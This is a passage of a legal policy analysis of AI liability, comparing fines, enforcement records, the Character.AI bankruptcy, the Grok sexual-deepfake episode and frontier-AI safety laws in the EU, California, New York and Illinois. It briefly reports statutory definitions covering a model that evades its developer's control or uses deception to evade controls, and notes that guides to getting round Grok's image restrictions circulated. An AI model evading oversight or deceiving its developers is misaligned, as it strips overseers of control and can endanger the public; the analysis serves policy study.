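| Colorado's 2026 AI act | $20,000 | Per violation |
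| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | Per violation |
| Texas's AI statute | $200,000 | Per violation that the company cannot correct |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | $1 million | Per violation |
| FTC Act | $53,088 | Per violation of an order, or knowing violation of a rule |

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act's 3 percent penalty tier does not cover the Article 27 duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, so the penalty for skipping one depends on national law.

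For a company with a worldwide turnover of 10 billion, 3 percent is 300 million. Assuming euros and dollars are equal in value, it would take 15,000 violations at $20,000 each in Colorado, or 120,000 at $2,500 each in California, to reach the same amount. A court can reach these totals quickly if it counts each affected person as a separate violation.

The retail chain in Denver received 40,000 applications for 200 jobs. If it never sent the 39,800 rejected applicants the explanations that Colorado requires, a court could count one violation and impose at most $20,000, or count each missing explanation and impose up to $796 million. The Colorado Consumer Protection Act supports the higher count because it treats a breach as a separate violation for each consumer or transaction. The chain could avoid the penalty by sending the explanations within the cure period, unless its violation was knowing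 or repeated. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists that exception as part of the new law.

In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, but had counted each brochure or other communication as a separate violation. The appeals court upheld about 240,000 of these violations. How violations are counted may also matter in California's suit against OpenAI.

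If a statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, it may create more liability than the legislature wants. An Illinois privacy statute lets people claim $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 for each reckless one, when a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent. In *Cothron v White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a restaurant chain had committed a new violation every time an employee scanned a finger. The company estimated that it could owe its roughly 9,500 employees more than $17 billion. At one negligent violation per employee, the total would have been about $9.5 million. In 2024 the legislature amended the statute to stop people recovering separately for each scan.

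Turnover-based fines avoid this problem because the maximum doesn't depend on how many people a breach affects. A drafter who prefers a penalty per violation should state whether violations are counted by person, decision, day or system.

### What companies have actually paid

Maximum fines are a poor guide to what authorities collect. The American company Clearview AI built a face recognition service from photographs it gathered online. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of €90.5 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that EU law does not apply to it. It had apparently paid none of the fines by October 2025, when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against it in Austria.

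Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI, which has an office in the EU, €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data and its weak age checks. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The authority also fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025.

Appeals also delay payment by larger companies. By early 2026 Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many American technology companies, had collected only about €20 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020. The authority cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. The AI Act has little enforcement record so far, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

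American results vary even more, and some are far larger than DoNotPay's $193,000. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years, about as much as the largest GDPR fine, for using face recognition on people's photographs without their consent. The Texas statute allowed up to $25,000 per violation, and Meta had millions of users, so it had good reason to settle. Settling also meant giving up its chance to appeal. A negotiated payment may bring in more money than a larger fine that a company can contest for years, although it leaves the legal question undecided.

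### When the company cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits can't have been the only cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

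On December 2 the company announced the results of its auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs would take over the platform for just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. Together the two sales would bring in about $52 million, roughly equal to six months of the company's losses at the August rate. A court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

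Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what is left with other unsecured creditors. They may also be unable to sue the new owner, because the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A teenager harmed in 2025 who has not yet sued could find the app still running under a new owner while the company that owes her compensation has almost nothing.

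A bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits, but regulators can still seek orders to protect the public, though they can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny reports that dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

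Making other companies liable too can protect claimants. Garcia also sued Google, which could afford to settle. The new EU directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so a claimant might be able to recover from the developer of an underlying model when a small chatbot company has failed. The claimant would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the rule doesn't help if the chatbot company built everything itself.

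Compulsory insurance would provide money in both cases. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to insure against it, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not propose such a law. The 2024 directive only allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, and requires the Commission to report on the availability of insurance by December 2030.

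Car insurance shows that compulsory cover can work, but insurers have decades of data on car accidents and very little on chatbots. One flaw in a widely used model could also injure thousands of people at once. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard clauses to business policies excluding injuries arising from generative AI. If a legislature made cover compulsory and no insurer offered it at an affordable price, the requirement would effectively shut smaller companies out of the market.

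Liability insurance still seems worth requiring for consumer chatbots that can cause physical or psychological injury, with a fixed minimum level of cover that insurers can price. A minimum of $100 million would be nearly twice what Character.AI's auction raised. The statute should let victims claim directly from the insurer. It should also require cover for claims made after the company has closed, because many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is running.

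Insurance would do much less for a rejected job applicant. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, and applicants who never learn that software marked them down don't file claims.

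## Testing both framings on diffuse harm

Insurance pays only if somebody files a claim, and people rarely do when harm is diffuse. Two hypothetical companies illustrate how each framing can address such harm.

Cedar, an online grocer, uses pricing software that charges each of five million customers $3 more than the price on the product page. Cedar gains $15 million, but an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than any one customer loses.

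Dahlia, a free video platform, uses a recommender, software that chooses what each viewer sees next. The recommender keeps people watching by showing them more and more clips about rigged elections. Over two years, the share of adults in one country who trust the vote count falls from 70 to 60 percent, and researchers attribute about half the fall to the recommender. Nobody at Dahlia wanted that result, most of the clips are lawful opinion, and no viewer can show that the recommender changed her mind.

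### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) explains why these cases need different remedies. Her example is a face recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. A man it wrongly flags suffers individual harm, and the harms to everyone it wrongly flags add up to collective harm. People the system never scans also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is societal harm.

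Cedar causes collective harm, because adding up the overcharges gives the whole loss. Dahlia causes societal harm. Even people who have never opened the app have to live in a country where fewer of their neighbours accept election results.

Smuha argues that individual rights often fail to protect against societal harm. People may not know that an AI system has affected them, or may be unable to prove it (what she calls the knowledge gap problem). If they do know, the harm may be too small to be worth challenging (the threshold problem). They may also have consented for personal gain, giving up a protection that other people needed (the egocentrism problem). Cedar's customers mainly face the threshold problem, while Dahlia's case involves all three. Its viewers accepted the terms in exchange for free videos, and their consent did not protect anyone else.

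Societal harm also tends to appear late and to have many causes. Dahlia could point out that politicians and rival platforms spread the same claims, and that the researchers attribute only half of the fall to its feed.

A more basic objection is that someone has to decide what counts as harm to society. If the vote count was unreliable, lower trust in it would be justified. A regulator with the power to decide whether that loss of trust was a harm could protect a government from criticism. Smuha accepts that interests such as the rule of law are hard to measure and suggests breaking them down into concrete elements, as existing rule-of-law indices do. That would work better for measuring the independence of judges than for deciding how much trust an election deserves.

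Her proposed remedies, borrowed from environmental law, mostly avoid the problem. They include impact assessments open to public comment, an independent body that monitors AI's effects, and rights to obtain information and challenge public decisions without showing a personal injury. An authority can check whether Dahlia studied the effects of its feed without deciding which beliefs are correct.

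### What the FTC counts as a substantial injury

The first part of the FTC's unfairness test requires substantial injury. In a statement to two senators, the FTC (1980) said it would not pursue trivial or speculative harm, but added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to the pest control company Orkin in 1988. Orkin had promised customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they renewed, then raised it. The increases brought in more than $7 million from about 200,000 contracts. The court accepted that each customer's annual loss might be small but found the injury substantial.

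Cedar would lose a similar case. Its customers lost a total of $15 million, could not reasonably avoid a charge that contradicted the displayed price, and got nothing in return. The FTC could also call the false price deceptive, so it would hardly need the footnote. The footnote would matter more if Cedar displayed the true price but quietly raised it by $3 for people who never compare prices. Cedar would then argue that those customers could have shopped elsewhere and that others paid less because of the same software. Under the 1980 statement, Cedar could not object that $3 is too little, but the FTC would still have to show that customers could not reasonably avoid the injury and that the benefits of the pricing did not outweigh it.

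State law poses a stronger threat. If 600,000 of the customers lived in California and a court counted one violation per customer, the maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation would total $1.5 billion, a hundred times what Cedar gained. A judge would probably impose far less, but Cedar would have good reason to settle. Customers would also have standing in federal court because losing $3 is a concrete injury, although Cedar's terms might require them to arbitrate individually.

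A rights-based framing adds little to a claim about the basic overcharge, because Cedar has not treated anyone unequally or exposed private information. The framing would become useful if the software charged more in mostly Black neighbourhoods. A court could then order Cedar to change how it sets prices, even if every displayed price was accurate.

The 1980 statement is much less help against Dahlia. According to the FTC, emotional impact and "other more subjective types of harm" do not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and it would not ban an advertisement for offending viewers' social beliefs. A large audience does not change this, because five million changed opinions do not add up to an injury under the test in the way that five million overcharges do. The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including regulatory burdens on the flow of information, and these would weigh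 against a rule about what people may see.

The statement includes an older example of societal harm. Campaigners had asked the FTC for a rule requiring fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans, some of which damage the ozone layer. The FTC refused because scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying the matter. It would probably also leave harm to elections to other bodies for the same reason.

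Deception law would apply to Dahlia only if it misled its users, for instance by promising a politically balanced feed. Constitutional law is another obstacle, because in *Moody v NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are protected expression. The Court left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to what users do, so Dahlia's defence that nobody chose the result could weaken its free speech argument.

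### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, comes closer to what Smuha proposed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take reasonable measures to reduce them. These risks include illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate and public health.

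Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes how the Commission applied these duties to a recommender in November. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or adequately reduced the risk that its feed draws people into long sequences of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Because the alleged breach lies in the feed's design and TikTok's poor study of it, the Commission does not have to prove that a particular teenager became ill.

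The six questions show how different the duties on Cedar and Dahlia are.

| Question | Cedar, under US consumer law | Dahlia, under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the duty protect? | Customers | Users and the wider public |
| Who owes it? | The grocer | The platform, if it has enough EU users |
| When does it begin? | When Cedar displays a price | Before any harm, with a new assessment at least once a year |
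| What counts as a breach? | A false price, or a substantial injury that meets the unfairness test | A careless risk assessment, or inadequate measures against the risk |
| Who can enforce it? | The FTC, attorneys general and customers | Mainly the Commission |
| What follows from a breach? | An order to stop, and possibly refunds and penalties | An order to comply, and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

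The DSA combines the two framings. Its list of fundamental rights includes the high level of consumer protection that the EU's Charter promises, so a platform may have to treat widespread small losses as a systemic risk. If Cedar sold through a very large marketplace, the marketplace would have to consider the overcharging too. Two days ago the Commission applied the risk duties to financial losses. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of views, and the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual reports even though Meta had identified it. The Commission suggested remedies such as verifying advertisers, which would prevent losses without anyone tracing each victim. Meta can still contest the finding.

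The DSA does not cover most AI systems because they are not part of a large platform or search engine. Lund argues in *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI because they concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm. The DSA fills part of that gap for Dahlia, since its duties extend to lawful clips that affect an election. Those duties would not apply to fifty smaller apps using the same recommender if each had fewer than 45 million users.

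### Large-scale infringements under Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. In draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission interpreted this category as covering only breaches that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale.

Under that reading, a vendor whose hiring tool unlawfully rejects thousands of disabled applicants would have to report a rights infringement, but a vendor whose tool rejects one would not. In court, by contrast, a person with a clear individual injury is usually in a better position than thousands of people with small ones. The Commission's reading spares authorities from handling large numbers of individual complaints, but vendors need not report the early cases that might reveal a pattern.

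Neither Cedar nor Dahlia would have to report anything, because grocery pricing and video recommendation are not high-risk uses. The list of high-risk uses does include systems intended to influence how people vote, but Dahlia intended only to keep people watching.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that users could do this with ordinary photos posted online. Grok produced millions of sexually explicit images of women and children, according to Euronews (2026). At least 23,000 showed the sexual abuse of children, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

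Each person in these pictures was harmed individually, and many could prove it by showing the image. The harm was also societal, because any woman who posted a photograph had reason to fear the same treatment, and some would stop posting. Several authorities responded to the same conduct within weeks, which allows an unusually direct comparison of their laws.

| Place | Authority | Legal basis | Main step in 2026 | Force of that step |
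|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission | DSA risk duties | Formal investigation, January 26 | Could lead to a fine; no outcome by December 3 |
| Netherlands | Amsterdam District Court | GDPR and tort law | Injunction, March 26 | Binding, with €100,000 for each day of breach |
| California | Attorney general | Unfair Competition Law, and statutes on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Demand to stop, January 16 | Requires a lawsuit to become binding |
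| Brazil | Data protection authority, consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors | Data protection law and Consumer Code | Recommendation, January 20; order, February 11 | Order binding, with a threat of daily fines |
| Canada | Privacy commissioner | Federal privacy law | Wider investigation of X, January 15 | Commissioner can recommend changes but not order them |

The company made its main changes before any of these authorities issued a binding order to stop. On January 9 it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which many critics saw as charging for the abuse. On January 14 it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents, and the British regulator had opened an investigation. California's attorney general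 also announced an investigation on January 14. It is impossible to say which of these actions influenced the company most, and bad publicity may have influenced it more than any of them.

The changes did not end the problem. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reports that regulators in Brazil, Canada and the US continued their work despite xAI's assurances. In June, a *Wired* investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes still on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

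### How each framing reached the victims

A simple deception claim would not have covered most of these victims. xAI openly advertised a "spicy" mode for generating images, and subscribers who wanted sexual pictures got roughly what it promised. The people harmed were in the photographs and had often bought nothing from xAI.

California could still use a consumer statute, because its Unfair Competition Law treats a business practice that breaks another law as unfair competition. The attorney general could so rely on statutes against sexual deepfakes without showing that anyone had misled a buyer. Brazil's authorities could combine data protection law, which covers everyone in the photographs, with a consumer code that extends some protection to bystanders.

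In the Netherlands, Offlimits, an organisation that fights online sexual abuse, brought the case. Dutch law lets such organisations sue in the public interest, so the victims did not each have to find a lawyer or relive the abuse in court. The daily penalty made it expensive for xAI to delay. The order was based partly on data protection, a fundamental right in the EU, but a consumer organisation with the same power to seek an injunction could have won much the same result.

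US federal law now uses consumer enforcement for this kind of harm too. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove intimate images, including those made by AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That person does not have to be a customer. The FTC can treat a failure to remove the images as a violation of its rules and seek civil penalties. But the removal duty took effect only in May 2026, after the worst of the Grok episode, and it helps only once the victim has found the image.

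The DSA should have been the best preventive tool, since it already applied to X before Grok produced the pictures. Vergnolle found that X did not list Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, although it had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A duty to assess risks is weak if a company can leave out its most dangerous feature and nobody objects until the harm is public.

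The Commission's Grok investigation has been slow, but its length is not unusual. In an earlier DSA case, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the investigation. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed corrections in July 2026. At the same pace, the Grok investigation would lead to a fine in early 2028.

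### The ban on nudification apps

The EU also wrote a new prohibition, which has applied since December 2. In March 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, added it to the Commission's original Omnibus proposal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Under Article 5 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not supply an AI system whose intended purpose is to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose image generator is also illegal if both of these are true:

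- Its design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- It lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second condition matters most for a system like Grok. xAI could not defend itself by saying that users chose the prompts, because the provider has to anticipate foreseeable misuse. The ban does allow it to argue that its safeguards were adequate even though some users evaded them. The *Wired* findings would weaken that defence if similar images were still easy to make after December 2. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of creating the prohibited images.

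Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the legislation, said that victims had for too long been left to seek a remedy and that the EU was now stopping the abuse "at source" (quoted in Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban's wording supports him, because an authority can act against an app before anyone has identified a victim. Breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines.

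The ban also offers a route to enforcement that most of the AI Act lacks. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* states that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the prohibition directly in court. Courts can more easily accept direct enforcement of a clear ban than of a duty to manage risks, though claimants will still depend on national law for procedure and any damages.

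Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another provision when it had not vigorously enforced its existing ones. She has a point about Grok, since the DSA already covered X. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the DSA applied to Grok because X is a large platform, and does not cover stand-alone nudification apps. The new ban covers those apps wherever they operate in the EU.

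Although the law now covers nudification sites, nine of the ten leading ones were still available in the EU on the day the ban began, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only one that appeared to have gone was subject to Estonian law. Together, the ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to test a law, but authorities had had since July to prepare. In mid-2026, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press, for *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, that the EU had not yet fully settled how national authorities and the AI Office would divide enforcement.

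The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Going through these companies may work faster than pursuing each operator, because an anonymous operator abroad can ignore a fine but still needs people to find its website. The requests rely on the DSA, so in practice the older law may be used to enforce the new one.

### What stopped the harm

xAI's own restrictions reduced the abuse first. They came within weeks, when several governments were threatening action and two had blocked the service. Later measures added pressure where an authority or court could make continued abuse expensive, as in Amsterdam and Brazil. The common features were a duty that protected people who had bought nothing, a claimant or authority that could act for all of them, and a quick order directed at the system itself. California obtained the first feature through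 a consumer statute and the Netherlands through data protection law, so neither framing had a monopoly on it. Speed depended on procedure. The Commission and the Amsterdam court both had rights-based rules to apply, but only the court had acted by spring.

The authorities could also point to images that anyone could see and nobody seriously defended as lawful. They would lack that advantage against Dahlia. A feed that gradually lowers trust in elections leaves no single picture to show a judge, and people will disagree about whether the change is harmful. A daily penalty would be hard to justify because a court could not tell Dahlia exactly what to stop. For that kind of harm, a legislature would do better to require the platform to test how its feed changes what people see and believe, and to give independent researchers access to the data. It should also let the regulator choose which features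 the assessment covers, so that a company cannot leave one out as X left out Grok.

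## Testing both framings on catastrophic risk

With Dahlia, the difficulty is proving that harm has happened, but a law on catastrophic risk has to work before any harm occurs.

Suppose Elm, an AI developer with $2 billion in assets and $400 million in yearly revenue, trains a model that can guide an untrained person through making a lethal virus. Elm sells access only to approved laboratories. A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and somebody uses them to start an outbreak that kills 20,000 people in three countries.

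### Victims nobody can name in advance

Elm's customers are laboratories, and they got the product they paid for. Elm never advertised its security, so there is no false claim to challenge. The FTC's unfairness test fits a little better. In the FTC's 1980 statement, the footnote on small harms to many people also covers conduct that raises "a significant risk of concrete harm". The FTC could argue that careless storage of the weights raised such a risk, and that nobody could avoid it. But to prevent the outbreak, the FTC would have to act before the theft and persuade a court that an injury was "likely" when its probability might be one in a thousand. Elm would also argue that a person who catches a virus is not acting as a consumer.

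The right to life protects everyone in the three countries, but unless a statute binds Elm, people could usually use that right only to bring a claim against a state. Before the outbreak, no one can show that they will be among the dead.

Compensation fails too. At $5 million per death, Elm would owe $100 billion and could pay only 2 percent of it. That limit affects Elm's decisions long before any theft occurs. Suppose $10 million of extra security would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of the outbreak. The expected loss to society is $100 million, so the security is worth buying. But Elm can't lose more than its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend five times as much. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A legislature that wants Elm to buy the security has to require it directly and have somebody check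 that Elm complies.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models capable enough to pose systemic risk, which carry extra safety duties. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on these models. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

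The definition does not require a minimum number of deaths. Elm's model qualifies on public health grounds. A model that could identify anonymous protesters from their writing style might qualify on fundamental rights grounds, even if nobody died.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less. Under Article 55, the provider must then:

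- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use
- document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

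The cybersecurity duty matters most for Elm. If Elm's security was inadequate, it was in breach before the theft, and the Commission would not have to show that anyone was likely to die.

An incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, counts as serious under the Act if it causes any of these results, even indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
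- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The rights framing has a practical effect here because a provider may have to report a breach that injures nobody physically. But the list covers only harms that have already occurred, so Elm could argue that it need not report the theft of the weights until someone falls ill.

### The Code of Practice

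The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly closes that gap. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and providers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 55 still binds both companies.

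A company that follows the safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that level, usually with outside evaluators, and does not go ahead if the risk is too high. By the time it releases the model, it must send the AI Office a report on the results.

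The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The five-day rule expressly covers the theft of model weights, so Elm would have to report the theft within five days, even if no one had fallen ill yet.

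The main weakness is that the company sets its own level of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge that level, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. How well this oversight works depends on whether officials can judge a pathogen test as competently as the company that ran it.

Coverage before release is also uncertain. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. According to a recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a recital cannot override an article. A developer that used a dangerous model only internally could at least argue that Article 55 did not yet apply.

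### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for the largest AI developers, and all three define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

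- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition covers Elm's stolen weights because it includes the word "storage". It also requires a single incident, so it excludes Birch's unreliable health chatbot, even if the chatbot's advice poisoned 60 users one at a time. It does not cover discrimination or lost trust in elections at all.

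A model creates no catastrophic risk by giving out information that is publicly available in similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. Elm therefore has a defence if a textbook prints the recipe, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. This rule is stricter than the likely position in Strasbourg, where a freely available rival model could weaken a claim considerably.

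Each act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), California's count includes fine-tuning, the training a developer does after the main run. Computing power is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less computing, and the state definitions, unlike the EU's, include no power to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

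Most of the duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's test was originally how much a developer spent on computing, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state has since adopted California's revenue test. With revenue of $400 million, Elm would not have to write a safety framework in any of the three states. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the civil penalties for missing reports apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. A revenue test spares start-ups from paperwork they can't afford, but it is a poor test for catastrophic risk because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

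### A framework the developer writes itself

A company above the threshold must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The American acts are therefore clearer than the AI Act about models that are never released.

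The state acts are weaker on substance than Article 55, which requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk. They require a company to describe its approach and keep to it, so a company that sets a very high threshold for concern can comply by following a lax plan. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

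The reporting duty has the same timing problem as the EU's definition. New York and Illinois count the following as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

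Only a model's deception counts before any harm has occurred. The other incidents require a death, an injury or, for a catastrophic risk, more than $1 billion in property damage. Elm would have no duty to report the theft until the virus had injured somebody. The 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life would not help, because it applies only to an event already on the list. California's lawmakers made this choice deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes to the bill that limited some incident categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower duty saves officials from sorting through minor security failures, but if a weapon spreads by itself, they may not be warned until it is too late for the warning to be useful.

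### Illinois's outside auditors

Someone also has to notice when a company breaks its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that compliance with California's SB 53 will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York legislators removed a requirement for outside auditors from their bill before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

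Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its yearly audits do not begin until 2028.

The Illinois Senate's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes how the audits would work. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not tie the fee to the result. It must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

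The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The auditor would catch a company that skipped its tests but could approve one whose tests were too easy. The developer also chooses the auditor, so even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Having the state assign auditors from an approved list would remove that reason. Even without that change, an auditor who reviews internal files every year is much more likely to find a breach than an attorney general who relies on news reports.

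### Four laws compared

| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois (Senate's version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Among the most capable models; presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Preventive duties | Evaluate, mitigate, secure | Publish and follow a framework; report on internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement naming major owners | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
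| Reporting deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Enforcer | The Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency |
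| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Private right of action | None in the Act | Only for employees punished for reporting dangers | None | None |

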